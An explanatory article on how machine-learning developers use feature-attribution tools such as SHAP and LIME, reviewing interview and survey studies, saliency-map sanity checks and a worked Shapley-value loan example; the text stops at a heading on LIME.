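# How machine-learning developers use explainability tools in practice

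## Model developers, feature attribution and two kinds of sanity check

A machine-learning model turns an input, such as a loan application or a photograph, into a prediction. It does this using numerical settings called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the predictions fit a large set of examples. A big model has millions or billions of weights, and reading them would not help anyone see why one applicant scored badly. Explainability tools are software meant to explain such results. The most popular kind marks the parts of an input that influenced a particular prediction.

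Model developers, who build, train or maintain models, use explainability tools for different purposes than system users, who work only with a model's outputs. Developers can retrain a model and do so repeatedly, while a bank clerk looking at a credit score cannot retrain the model that produced it.

### The development cycle

The developer collects and labels data, trains a model on one part, tests it on another, looks through the errors, changes something and trains again. When the results are good enough, the model goes into use. This loop continues afterwards because live data drift away from the training data and new errors appear.

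When developers try to improve a model, they usually change the data. In the summer of 2023, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning, six of them developers, for *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024). The developers mostly used a standard model with standard settings and put their effort into the data. They described ordinary faults in it, such as missing entries, wrong labels, outdated records and a column in the wrong unit of length.

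Explanation can enter this loop at several points. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies and found that some of them worried about explanation before any model existed. They chose input variables that experts in the field could understand, and in banking they worked with auditors to write a "model white paper" justifying each one. An explainability tool can't be used at that stage because there is no model to explain. It becomes useful in testing, when the developer can see which variables drive the predictions and judge whether they should. It can also help the developer find what drove a particular wrong answer, or compare a new version of the model with the old one. After release, it may help trace a failure, although several interviewees had to look for causes in the surrounding software, which an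 explanation of the model alone may not reveal.

### Features, attributions and faithfulness

Features are the separate parts of an input, such as the columns of a table, the pixels of an image, or the words and punctuation marks of a text. A feature attribution gives each feature a score for its contribution to one prediction.

A hypothetical bank scores applicants by doubling their income in tens of thousands and subtracting three times their number of missed payments. An applicant with an income of 40,000 and two missed payments scores 8 − 6 = 2. The average applicant, with an income of 50,000 and one missed payment, scores 10 − 3 = 7. The first applicant scores 5 points below average, 2 because of the lower income and 3 because of the extra missed payment, so the attribution is −2 for income and −3 for missed payments.

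For a model f and an input x with d features, an attribution is a list of d scores. In the strictly additive case, the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is a reference input, here the average applicant. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call this property completeness, and only some methods have it. They also stress that somebody has to choose the reference. If the same applicant is instead compared with a typical rejected one, who has an income of 30,000, three missed payments and a model score of −3, the attribution becomes +2 and +3. Both signs flip even though the model and the applicant are unchanged. Sarpong and Commey's central claim is that every attribution method relies on assumptions of this sort.

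They also distinguish attribution from causation. The −3 is not a prediction of how the score would change if the applicant became a better payer, because their other finances would probably change too.

For images, developers usually view the scores as a heatmap laid over the picture, called a saliency map. If a model labels a photograph "bird", the developer hopes to see the bright patches on the bird. For text, the scores attach to words. A well-known case is 20Newsgroups, a collection of posts sorted by topic. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni explain in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* that some punctuation marks appear more often under one topic merely because of how its contributors write, and a model can learn to sort posts by them. The punctuation is a spurious cue because it goes with the right answer in the training data but isn't a sound reason for it. A model that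 relies on it may be accurate on similar posts but can do poorly on text from elsewhere.

All three cases are local explanations, because each concerns one prediction. A global explanation describes a model's behaviour over many predictions, for instance by ranking features by their overall importance. Training data attribution is another kind of explanation, which identifies the training examples behind a prediction rather than the features. In the standard definition that Nguyen and colleagues give, a training example's score is the model's error on a test case after retraining without that example, minus its error with the example included. In the newsgroup case, feature attribution would pick out the punctuation mark, and training data attribution would pick out the old posts that made the mark look informative. Developers do much of their repair work in the data, so training data attribution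 may bring them closer to a fix.

The bank's formula needs no explainability tool because its two coefficients, 2 and −3, are already the explanation. The same is true of a short decision tree. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reserve the word "interpretable" for models like these, whose logic is explicit by design and small enough for a person to follow. Hong and colleagues point out that even a transparent model becomes hard to understand when it has very many variables or rules. Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer interpretable models where they are feasible, but nobody knows how to build interpretable versions of many modern systems, including large language models.

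Developers can explain those systems only post hoc, using a separate procedure, run after training, that produces an account of the model's behaviour. SHAP and LIME, two widely used attribution tools, both work this way. Because the procedure is separate from the model, its account can be wrong. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. Anyone can check an attribution for the bank's formula by arithmetic, but for a neural network there is no known correct answer to check against, and a heatmap can look reasonable to a person while having little to do with the network's computation.

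### Two meanings of "sanity check"

Practitioners and researchers both speak of sanity checks, and they often mean different things.

In the practitioners' sense, a sanity check tests the model. The developer runs an explanation tool to see what drove the predictions and compares that with what a knowledgeable person would expect. Two developers in Nguyen and colleagues' interviews, both in health care, were in the group that used explanations to debug single examples or as "a sanity check for model reasoning". This use can be called a *reasoning check*. For example, a bird classifier fails the check if it depends on the branch rather than the bird.

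For researchers, a sanity check tests the explanation method itself. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced one such check, the *randomisation test*, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Everything a model has learned is in its weights, so destroying the weights should change an explanation of the model. They took Inception v3, an image classifier with good accuracy, and a photograph of a junco, a small songbird. Starting at the output end, they replaced the learned weights with random numbers, one block of layers after another, and recomputed the heatmap each time. They measured the change by rank correlation, which shows how closely the pixels kept the same order of importance.

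Heatmaps from guided backpropagation, a method that works backwards from the prediction to the pixels and discards negative signals on the way, barely changed as Adebayo and colleagues replaced the network's learned weights with random ones. In one image, a bird was still visible after all the learned weights were gone. They got strikingly similar pictures from an edge detector, an image-processing routine that traces sharp outlines without using a model.

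A developer who runs guided backpropagation on the junco sees a neat outline of the bird and passes the model. But the same outline would have appeared with any weights, so the developer still doesn't know whether the model is sound or depends on the branch.

The reverse combination, in which the method passes the randomisation test but the model fails the reasoning check, is the useful one. Suppose a text classifier computes its score for a topic as 0.2 times the number of topical words plus 3 times the number of exclamation marks. One of the simplest attribution methods is the gradient, which measures how much the score moves when a feature moves slightly, and here it returns exactly 0.2 and 3. Changing the weights changes the explanation, as Adebayo and colleagues note for any linear model of two features, so the method passes the randomisation test. The model fails the reasoning check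 badly, and the developer knows to repair its reliance on exclamation marks.

In a second version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels at random and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can do no better than chance on new images. If its heatmaps match those of a network trained on the correct labels, they cannot reflect any real link between images and labels.

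The plain gradient and Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from a network's last convolutional layer, passed both versions. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, had mixed results. Its positive and negative scores lost their order almost as soon as the scrambling began, but the shape of the bird stayed visible, so someone who only looked at the picture could have missed the change.

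Passing the test proves little, because an explanation can change with the weights and still misdescribe them. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the test as the bare minimum that any explanation method should meet. The result also depends on the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied the test to networks that locate objects in images. One variant of guided backpropagation failed on one detector but passed on another, where its heatmaps turned into noise as they should. A developer therefore cannot rely on a pass that was published for a different model.

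The two meanings of "sanity check" make surveys easy to misread. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' questionnaire, 13 of 34 respondents said they had checked their explanations by "sanity checks relevant to the problem domain". That wording sounds much more like comparing explanations with expert expectations than like scrambling weights, so these 13 respondents may not have run a randomisation test.

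### What other people want from an explanation

Each audience wants something different from an explanation of the bank's decision about the applicant with the two missed payments. The developer wants to know whether the model handled the case properly or whether, for example, somebody entered the income in the wrong currency. The applicant wants a reason for the refusal. The head of AI at a bank told Hong and colleagues that its representatives would like to grant more loans, so they look for an explanation that suggests how to turn a refusal into an acceptance. Auditors, who examine models for legal compliance, want to see that the choice of features creates no legal risk.

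One attribution is unlikely to serve every audience. "Missed payments: −3" may be what the developer needs, but the applicant cannot undo a missed payment. Similarly, a data scientist who built models for hospitals told Hong and colleagues that physicians would rather learn which aspects of a patient they could change. Nguyen and colleagues' system users worried instead about how far to trust the system, and some had no interest in its training data. Engineers use the tools mainly for debugging and model development, according to earlier research summarised in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026).

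Hong and colleagues found that one person may hold several of these roles, and a developer who has to defend a model to a sceptical client may want a persuasive picture more than an accurate one.

### How researchers study practice

Most evidence about developers' habits comes from asking them. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners, published up to August 2025, on fairness, explainability, privacy and related subjects. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, with 27 participants on average. Surveys appeared in 28 and workshops in 26. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people at work, and two used controlled experiments. Most of the 161 studies concerned older predictive models rather than generative AI, and nine included participants from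 Asia.

Interviews are useful for learning why people do things and for discovering practices that researchers did not anticipate. Nguyen and colleagues did not expect to hear that a developer used explanations to win customers over to a model, and a questionnaire might well have had no option for that answer. But two developers out of ten interviewees are too few to estimate how common a practice is across the profession, and people may describe their routines as more orderly than they are.

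Surveys yield percentages, but the researcher fixes the possible answers in advance, which risks ambiguity, as the sanity-check question shows. The percentages also describe only the people who replied. Of the 34 respondents in Moshkovitz and colleagues' main analysis, 24 worked in academia and six in industry, so the results are weak evidence about companies.

One advantage of forum posts is that no researcher prompted them. *Exploring the black box* sorted discussions of explainability on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites into ten topics. It found that these discussions had risen steadily since late 2015 and that troubleshooting tools was among the most popular topics. But people post when they are stuck, so forums contain little about tools that work at the first attempt or developers who give up without asking for help. Many questions about a tool could mean that it is troublesome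 or that many people use it.

Experiments are the only one of these methods that can show whether an explanation makes a difference. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's 2021 survey of 15 studies describes an experiment in which crowdworkers, paid online for small tasks, looked at explanations of ten newsgroup predictions and marked words that should not have counted. The researchers deleted those words from the training data and retrained the model, which generalised better after each of three rounds. This is decent evidence that the procedure can work, though the crowdworkers were not developers and were not building a product. Other experiments replace people with a program that always gives the correct feedback, which is faster and cheaper but leaves out the mistakes and frustration of real users.

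Nearly all of this work is biased towards people already involved with explainability. Hong and colleagues invited acquaintances in industry who had dealt with interpretability or had to communicate a model's results, then asked them to suggest others. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed people with direct experience of explainability methods, and concede that those who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. People who ask a forum how to fix a SHAP plot are already using SHAP. These samples can show how users of the tools behave, but they are likely to overstate how many developers use them. Nguyen and colleagues also recruited through their own network, but they required experience with machine learning in a high-risk field, not with explainability. Seven of their ten interviewees reported little or no use of explainability.

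## Who uses explainability tools, and for what

Nguyen and colleagues interviewed six developers and four system users in 2023. All four users and three of the developers made little or no use of explanations. The other three developers clearly used them. One worked on autonomous vehicles in the United States, one in telecommunications in the Netherlands and one in health care in Belgium.

Three of the four system users had software that came without explanations, and some of them had never heard of explainability tools. The fourth worked with radiology images and had seen heatmaps on them, but found that they explained only part of a diagnosis. For example, a highlight over the lower lungs next to the diagnosis "atelectasis", a partial collapse of the lung, did not show why the model had ruled out fluid around the lung. The paper gives no comparable reasons for the three developers, one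 of whom built software that monitors animal populations with little human involvement.

### Four uses, three developers

The developers who used explanations relied on SHAP or attention visualisation, which shows the weights that some neural networks compute for the parts of an input as they process it. Nguyen and colleagues identified four uses in the interviews.

The most common use of explainability tools was to study single predictions, especially wrong ones, while developing a model. The developer in Belgium, whose models helped decide where to run pharmaceutical studies, related the input features of concrete examples to good or poor predictions. The paper reports that all three developers used explanations in model development, but it quotes only this developer's description of the procedure.

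The same developer ran reasoning checks, which in exploratory projects meant looking at what guided the predictions on the test set and whether that fitted the true values. Nguyen and colleagues list a second developer, who worked in health care in Pakistan, as doing this too. But they also count that person among the seven who used explanations little or not at all, and they quote nothing from the interview about reasoning checks, so the evidence is clear only for the first developer.

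The telecommunications developer wanted to use a model to learn about a problem with the company's products. The company already knew the problem occurred, so predicting it added little, but a model that could predict it might also show which factors contributed to it.

The fourth use was persuading customers, and the evidence again comes from the developer in Belgium. This developer said that customers would probably be happy with a highly accurate model, but that accuracy alone would not fully convince them, and that "SHAP definitely helps".

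One developer supplied the main evidence for three of the four uses. Without that interview, the paper would contain almost nothing about reasoning checks or customers.

The telecommunications developer and the one in Belgium both added that explanations are not useful to a business department until the model performs well. Interviewees also said that usefulness depended on having time to study an explanation and being able to act on it. Even so, five of the ten called explanations useful in their work, though three of those five made little or no use of them.

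### Engineers as the main audience in 2020

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020) had a much larger sample, about fifty people from about thirty organisations. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues divided these people into two groups and asked each group different questions.

The first group was about twenty data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not use explainability tools. Most struggled to find out why a model did badly on certain inputs. One had a model with sixty features and wondered whether five would work as well. Others wanted a warning when live data drifted from the training data, reasons to give customers who complained, or material for the internal audits that banks must do. They were describing hopes rather than experience, and the interviewers encouraged those hopes by asking whether explainability would help with the "pain points" they had just described.

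The second group matters more here because its members could describe explanations their organisations had used. It had about thirty people from about twenty organisations, most of them members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for the field. About a third were executives, half were researchers or engineers, and the rest were professors who had advised companies.

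Feature attribution was by far the most popular technique in this group. Its most common form was the Shapley value, a game-theory method of dividing credit that SHAP approximates. The explanations went mainly to engineers, who used them to check and debug models, and seldom to the people the models affected. Bhatt and colleagues list eight deployments. The audience was engineers in five of them and loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators in the other three.

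In one of their cases, an organisation helped financial institutions explain credit risk models. The institution's data scientists first trained a model to the accuracy they wanted. Before launch, risk analysts reviewed Shapley explanations to see whether the model relied on the features a person would use for the same task. The organisation had also tried LIME, but found that its explanations often clashed with human intuition. That is a doubtful reason for preferring one tool to another. A faithful explanation of a bad model should clash with intuition, so the clashes may have come from flaws in the models rather than errors in LIME's explanations.

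Another organisation analysed video of drivers' faces. Its engineers used heatmaps on very small datasets to find out why a model detected smiles that were not there, and whether its correct detections were based on the mouth. They also found that a model trained to detect raised cheeks was relying on the mouth, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. The method did not work on larger collections. An engineer can study the heatmaps for one video, but not for 100 million frames, and averaging them is useless because the same pixel may show a mouth in one frame and a window in the next.

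Organisations were often interested in tools they had not deployed. More than half favoured a method called influence functions for training data attribution, but only one had deployed it, to explain car insurance premiums. The method was slow to compute and kept returning the same few highly unusual drivers, whichever customer the organisation asked about.

### Single cases, features and whole models

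Hong and colleagues' 22 interviews, published the same year, cover the developer's side more fully. The interviewees looked at a model in three ways.

Developers examined instances, which are single cases or small groups of cases. They worked with experts in the field to assemble test cases on which the model had to behave in a certain way, and they searched for unusual cases where it might fail. Many had also experimented with LIME or SHAP to understand how the model had arrived at surprising results. The researchers summarise the reaction to these tools as "general uneasiness". A data scientist in banking called LIME "highly volatile" because its results changed from run to run with the random seed and the choice of features. SHAP gave this person consistent results, but they added, "I'm not saying that's good enough".

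Developers ranked features by their importance across many predictions and checked whether the order was plausible. The head of a consulting firm found the strongest features rather banal because they confirmed what everyone knew. The fifth or sixth feature was more likely to be new, and to be something the client could influence.

They also compared whole models, either a new version with an old one or two versions trained on different features. Many interviewees considered this essential, but they had no established method or common set of tools for it.

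These developers thus wanted more than per-example debugging. The feature ranking is a global explanation, but nobody Bhatt and colleagues interviewed reported deploying a global technique. Both findings can be true, because a developer can rank features on a laptop during testing without the company deploying the ranking as a product or a fixed step. Bhatt and colleagues also chose to focus on local explanations, so they had less reason to ask about rankings.

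Both studies record how companies worked with conventional predictive models around 2020. Several later studies show whether the pattern lasted.

### SHAP and LIME in newer interviews

For *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 practitioners from 11 companies, nine of them German. Nine participants worked for providers of AI systems and four in the car industry.

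Their abstract overstates the use of SHAP and LIME by describing them as frequently used, since five of the 14 participants named one or both. The researchers report in their overview that eight participants had "no standard practices" for explaining their systems, although two of them mentioned SHAP elsewhere in the interview. Others improvised. One attached statistics to a system's decisions after it had made them, and another used principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to judge how much each feature contributed.

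Four of the five participants who named SHAP or LIME saw engineers and other technical staff as the audience. Practitioners had no comparable standard method for end users, and ten of the 14 said that explaining a system to non-technical people was difficult. This agrees with what Bhatt and colleagues found four years earlier. Three participants described explanation as a debugging aid for developers.

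The numbers are much higher in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, for which Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 specialists in language processing between December 2023 and September 2024. According to the paper's list, ten worked in industry and five at universities, across nine countries. Eight used SHAP, seven used LIME and six used gradient-based methods such as integrated gradients. The interviewees applied these tools to models that detected hate speech, matched CVs to jobs or decided on insurance claims.

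According to the paper, every participant used SHAP, LIME or both. If that is right, the counts of eight and seven mean that nobody used both, which would be odd among specialists who compared explanations from different methods. The counts may include only the tool each person mentioned first or used most.

Only four of the 15 said their methods were sufficient for their goals. This is more telling than the finding that all 15 used the tools, because Dhaini and colleagues looked for people with at least two years' experience in explainable language processing. Such people were likely to use the tools and had good reason to think well of them. The question covered all of a person's methods together, so we can't tell whether the dissatisfaction was with SHAP, LIME or something else.

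The motives also differ from those of 2020. According to the summary of what each participant wanted from explanations, 13 of the 15 wanted to justify a model's results to users, clients or regulators, and four wanted to debug. The text mentions three more people who used explanations to investigate unexpected results, two of them in machine translation. A data scientist at a consultancy said that clients such as doctors "fear" systems that give no reasons, and that explanations removed an obstacle to selling such systems.

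Bhatt and colleagues recorded who looked at the explanations, while Dhaini and colleagues asked why people wanted them, so their findings don't establish that developers had turned from debugging to justification. For example, a developer may be the only person who opens a SHAP plot, but may do so because a client is worried about the model.

### Evidence of low use

Studies of software quality partly avoid the recruitment bias of interviews about explainability, because they approach developers about their work in general.

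Côté, Nikanjam and colleagues (2023) interviewed 42 people for *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* between July 2022 and February 2023. Fourteen worked for MoovAI, a Montreal company, and the researchers found most of the others through their GitHub profiles. Only one of the 42 reported using explanations in production to increase trust in a system.

This finding concerns one purpose at one stage, so it is not strong evidence that hardly anyone uses the tools. It leaves out developers who ran SHAP during testing and never showed the result to a user. The interviewers also asked about data collection, data preparation, evaluation, deployment and maintenance, but had no separate section on explanation, so a person who used explanations without trouble may never have mentioned them.

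Some interviewees had evidently tried the tools. Three distrusted the results, including one who saw SHAP-style scores give a variable a positive contribution when it should have been negative, which "produces more questions than answers". Four said that explaining predictions to non-technical people was hard. Another interviewee, who worked under regulatory constraints, preferred an interpretable model. In a later questionnaire with 21 respondents, Côté and colleagues found that explanations that made no sense and difficulty conveying explanations were among the more frequent problems. This suggests that developers do use the tools, since they would otherwise be unlikely to encounter senseless explanations often.

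Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed another general sample of practitioners for *Industry Practitioners' Perspectives on AI Model Quality*, first released in 2024. The 15 participants, from 15 companies in five countries, discussed nine qualities of a model, including explainability. Their ratings of its importance covered the full scale from one to five, whereas all 15 rated correctness at four or five.

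Two of the 15 developers described using explanations to diagnose "bad cases". One built recommendation systems and the other built models that look for security flaws in code. They isolate a clear failure, such as an irrelevant search result, then use an explainability tool to look for its cause, and use the finding to improve the model. Both worked for companies with more than 10,000 employees. Both also gave the highest rating to maintainability, the ease of updating and repairing a model, which fits their use of explanations to fix models. The other 13 may have debugged in the same way, but the paper gives no evidence that they did.

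### Why the counts differ

Reported use depends heavily on whom the researchers looked for and what they counted.

| Study | Condition for taking part | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Dhaini and colleagues | Two years in explainable language processing | 15 of 15 used SHAP or LIME |
| Hong and colleagues | Experience with interpretability, or a need to communicate model results | "Many" of 22 had tried methods such as LIME and SHAP |
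| Habiba and colleagues | Two years on AI projects | 5 of 14 named SHAP or LIME |
| Nguyen and colleagues | One month with machine learning, in a high-risk field | 3 of 10, all developers |
| Wang and colleagues | Two years of AI work in industry | 2 of 15 described debugging with explanations |
| Côté and colleagues | One year with machine learning | 1 of 42 used explanations in production to build trust |

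The highest figure comes from the study that required expertise in explanation, unlike the studies with low figures. The survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues belongs near the top for the same reason. None of the samples is random, and the right-hand column mixes several kinds of use, so an average of the figures would be meaningless.

The need for explainability also depends on the field. Two people who worked on financial fraud told Wang and colleagues that explainability was critically important because banks must be able to justify freezing a suspicious transaction to regulators. Seven of the 15 specialists whom Dhaini and colleagues interviewed said that explainability had been a main requirement in their projects, including people in finance and one who had worked with medical data. Three said it had been neither a requirement nor an extra. A developer whose software monitors wild animals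 does not have to explain its results to a regulator or a worried client.

The type of data affects which explanations are practical. A table has the same columns for every applicant, so the credit-risk organisation in the study by Bhatt and colleagues planned to average the scores for features such as income over thousands of people. The organisation with the driver videos could not do the same with pixels. In language processing, most of the projects described to Dhaini and colleagues were classification tasks, to which SHAP and LIME are well suited. The researchers expect developers to rely less on both tools as they move to large language models, because applying the tools to these models takes a great deal of computation. The interviews ended in September 2024, so teams that have since replaced a small classifier with a language model may already have changed their habits.

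Because of these differences, the studies can't show whether use changed over time. Nguyen and colleagues met more non-users than Hong and colleagues did, but use was not necessarily lower in 2023 than in 2020. Measuring a change would require asking similar developers the same questions several years apart, which none of these studies did.

### Where the studies agree

Investigating wrong predictions is the best-supported use. It came up in every study that asked developers directly about explanations, from Germany to North America, and in work on images, text and tables. But few people described it in any detail: one in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, two in the study by Wang and colleagues, and a handful in each of the others.

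The older studies in particular describe reasoning checks. The risk analysts did one when they reviewed Shapley explanations before a launch, as did the developers who ranked features to see whether the order was plausible. The check requires someone who knows what a plausible answer looks like, and developers often do not. The telecommunications developer told Nguyen and colleagues that the business side had to say whether the model was doing the correct thing. For this reason, a developer and an expert in the field often examine the same explanation.

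Hong and colleagues had already found several other people who, like the telecommunications developer, used models to learn about the world. A consultant had built a model of surgeons' future performance to find out what drives it. A data scientist at a social media company cared less about predicting which users would return than about what brought them back. A manufacturing researcher wanted to know why an oil pump had failed, so that the company could prevent the next failure. This use requires more of an explanation than debugging does. A developer who wants to repair a model needs to know what the model relied on, and a faithful attribution can show that. But even a perfectly faithful attribution describes only the model, which may have learned a coincidence, so it may not show the manufacturer what makes pumps fail.

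The use of explanations to persuade others is also older than the newer studies suggest. Many of the people Hong and colleagues interviewed said in 2020 that convincing others often came before their other reasons for explaining a model. One had used plots and explanations to win over a bank's internal auditors, who then allowed more freedom in the choice of models. Wang and colleagues present persuasion as part of a shift, arguing that developers once used explanations mainly for their own diagnosis but now care equally about users' trust. Fifty survey respondents rated their agreement with this at 4.18 out of 5 on average, but the statement combined several claims, so a respondent who thought only that explanations help with maintenance and trust might have agreed with the whole.

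A few of those interviewees admitted that including an explanation could reassure people whatever it contained, because it showed that the team had been careful. A researcher told Bhatt and colleagues that senior managers strongly promoted explainability and that it had become a box to tick for some organisations. A wrong explanation that looks sensible will reassure people or tick the box as well as a correct one, but in debugging it would lead the developer to fix the wrong thing.

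The studies that name tools also find that feature attribution is the most common approach, and that SHAP, or the Shapley values behind it, is the most common form of it. SHAP has a clear lead over LIME in the studies by Bhatt and colleagues and Habiba and colleagues, but leads by only one person in the study by Dhaini and colleagues. The popularity of these tools does not show that they work. The strongest complaints come from people who had used SHAP or LIME, such as the data scientist who got a different answer from LIME on each run and the developer who saw a contribution with the wrong sign.

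## What a call to SHAP or LIME computes

The data scientist whose LIME results changed from run to run and the developer who saw a contribution with the wrong sign had each called a library function and read its output. The calculation behind that output depends on settings that developers can easily leave at their defaults, and some of these settings could explain such complaints.

### The loan example

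A call to SHAP needs a trained model, an input to explain and some comparison data, called the background dataset. The general interface, `shap.Explainer`, accepts any function that turns rows of data into predictions. By default, it picks an algorithm to suit the model and the data, according to SHAP's documentation.

Suppose a bank's model predicts the risk that a borrower will default from income, existing debt and loan term. The average prediction for the bank's customers is 0.30, and the prediction for one applicant is 0.70. SHAP divides the difference of 0.40 among the three features.

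To do this, the library has to estimate what the model would predict if it knew only some of the applicant's features. Most models cannot run with a column missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from the background data. To see the effect of knowing only the duration, it takes a background customer, overwrites that customer's loan duration with the applicant's and runs the model. It repeats this for every background customer and averages the predictions. In this example the average is 0.50. The full set of averages is:

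| Known features of the applicant | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| Income | 0.20 |
| Debt | 0.40 |
| Duration | 0.50 |
| Income and debt | 0.30 |
| Income and duration | 0.50 |
| Debt and duration | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.70 |

Assume also that income, debt and duration are unrelated among the bank's customers. Real loan data are rarely so convenient.

### Averaging over every order

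The library could now reveal the applicant's features one at a time and record how the prediction changes. If it reveals income first, the prediction falls from 0.30 to 0.20, so income contributes −0.10. If it reveals duration first, the prediction rises to 0.50 and doesn't change when income is added, so income contributes nothing. The applicant's income evidently counts in their favour in general, but not on a loan this long.

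Neither order is more correct than the other. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved the same problem for games in which players earn a payoff together and then have to divide it. His solution averages each player's contribution over all possible orders. Three features can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | Income | Debt | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, duration | −0.10 | +0.10 | +0.40 |
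| Income, duration, debt | −0.10 | +0.20 | +0.30 |
| Debt, income, duration | −0.10 | +0.10 | +0.40 |
| Debt, duration, income | 0 | +0.10 | +0.30 |
| Duration, income, debt | 0 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Duration, debt, income | 0 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| **Average** | **−0.05** | **+0.15** | **+0.30** |

The averages are the Shapley values, and they sum to 0.40.

The usual formula goes through subsets of features instead of orders, because many orders share the same subsets. Let v(S) be the average prediction when only the features in S are known, and let M be the number of features. The Shapley value of feature i is

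φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every subset S that does not contain i. The right-hand bracket is the change in the prediction when feature i joins S. The left-hand bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S arrive before i. For income, S can be empty, debt alone, duration alone, or debt and duration together, with shares of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. The result is 1/3 × (−0.10) + 1/6 × (−0.10) + 1/6 × 0 + 1/3 × 0 = −0.05, as in the table.

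*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and gave a mathematical reason for using this average. Among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values meet three requirements: the contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's contribution does not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every subset. This theorem determines how to divide the 0.40 once the eight averages are fixed, but it doesn't specify how to obtain the averages, and most problems with SHAP come from that step.

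Lundberg and Lee also compared SHAP with people's own explanations. They described a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both and 0 for a patient with neither, then asked 30 online workers to divide the score of 2 between the symptoms. Shapley values give each symptom 1, the average of the 5 it adds when counted first and the 3 it subtracts when counted second. In this test and a similar one with 52 people, the answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the rival methods. The participants understood the toy models completely, so their intuition was a fairer basis for judging the methods than it would be for a real credit model.

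For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average, as in the bank's earlier formula with two coefficients.

### What the chart shows

SHAP can draw the result as a waterfall chart, which starts at the average prediction of 0.30, adds a bar for each feature and ends at the applicant's 0.70. A long bar for duration and a shorter one for debt raise the predicted risk, and a small bar for income lowers it. For a global explanation, the developer can compute the same values for thousands of applicants and rank the features by the average size of their bars.

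Once this applicant's debt and duration are known, adding income leaves the average prediction at 0.70. The −0.05 on the income bar comes entirely from orders in which income is added before duration, so it doesn't show that this applicant's income is keeping the risk down. A Shapley value averages over cases in which some of the model's inputs are treated as unknown, and it can therefore differ from the effect of changing one feature of the actual application.

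### Too many subsets

The number of subsets doubles with every added feature. Three features have 8 subsets, and 20 have about a million. One of Bhatt and colleagues' interviewees had a model with 60 features, which have more than a quintillion subsets. SHAP offers an exact method that tries every subset, but its documentation recommends this method only when fewer than about 15 features differ from the background.

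KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced for any type of model, tries a sample of the subsets. It treats each sampled subset as a row of zeros and ones, with a one for every known feature, and fits a weighted linear regression that predicts v(S) from the row. The coefficients are estimates of the Shapley values. For this to work, a subset with s known features out of M must have the weight

(M − 1) / [ (M choose s) × s × (M − s) ]

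where "M choose s" is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and full subsets, so the fitted line has to pass through the average prediction and the applicant's own. Very small and very large subsets count most. With ten features, a subset with one known feature has 70 times the weight of a subset with five.

By default, SHAP's function for this method, `KernelExplainer`, evaluates 2,048 samples plus two for every feature, or 2,168 for a model with sixty features. Each sample is run with every background row, so explaining one applicant with 100 background rows takes about 217,000 model predictions. That is quick for a small model but slow for a large neural network. The library draws the subsets at random, so the answer can vary a little between runs, and using more samples reduces the variation.

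### How TreeSHAP avoids the sampling

Many models for tabular data, including random forests and the gradient-boosted trees that the XGBoost library builds, are collections of decision trees. A tree sends an input left or right at each split until the input reaches a leaf, which holds a prediction. TreeSHAP uses this structure to calculate Shapley values without sampling.

The algorithm follows the applicant's branch when a tree splits on a known feature. If the feature is unknown, it follows both branches and weights their results by the number of training examples that went down each. Suppose a third of the bank's training loans went down the applicant's branch for duration, where the average risk is 0.50, and the rest went down the other, where it is 0.20. With duration unknown, the algorithm gets 1/3 × 0.50 + 2/3 × 0.20 = 0.30, which is the average in the loan example.

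Doing this separately for each subset would still take exponential time. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes how to send all the subsets through a tree together, tracking the share of subsets of each size that reaches each leaf. Only the features on a path matter to its leaf, so the running time depends on the depth of the trees and hardly at all on the total number of features. For M features and T trees, each with L leaves and a depth of D, the running time grows in proportion to T × L × D² instead of T × L × M × 2ᴹ. With 1,000 trees of depth six, 64 leaves per tree and 30 features, that is about 2 million steps instead of 2 quadrillion.

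TreeSHAP needs much less computation than even sampling methods. For the paper's experiments on a kidney disease dataset with 333 features, sampling would have needed almost two days of processor time to reduce random variation to a low level. TreeSHAP has no random variation. If the banking data scientist whom Hong and colleagues interviewed was using tree models, this may be why SHAP gave consistent results and LIME did not.

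An older shortcut, which SHAP still offers as the `approximate` option, uses only the order in which features appear in the tree. If the bank's tree splits on duration, then debt, then income, the shortcut returns +0.20 for duration, +0.20 for debt and 0 for income, as in the last order in the table. According to SHAP's documentation, this method puts too much weight on the lower splits. In the loan example, it makes debt look as important as duration.

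### LIME's simpler model

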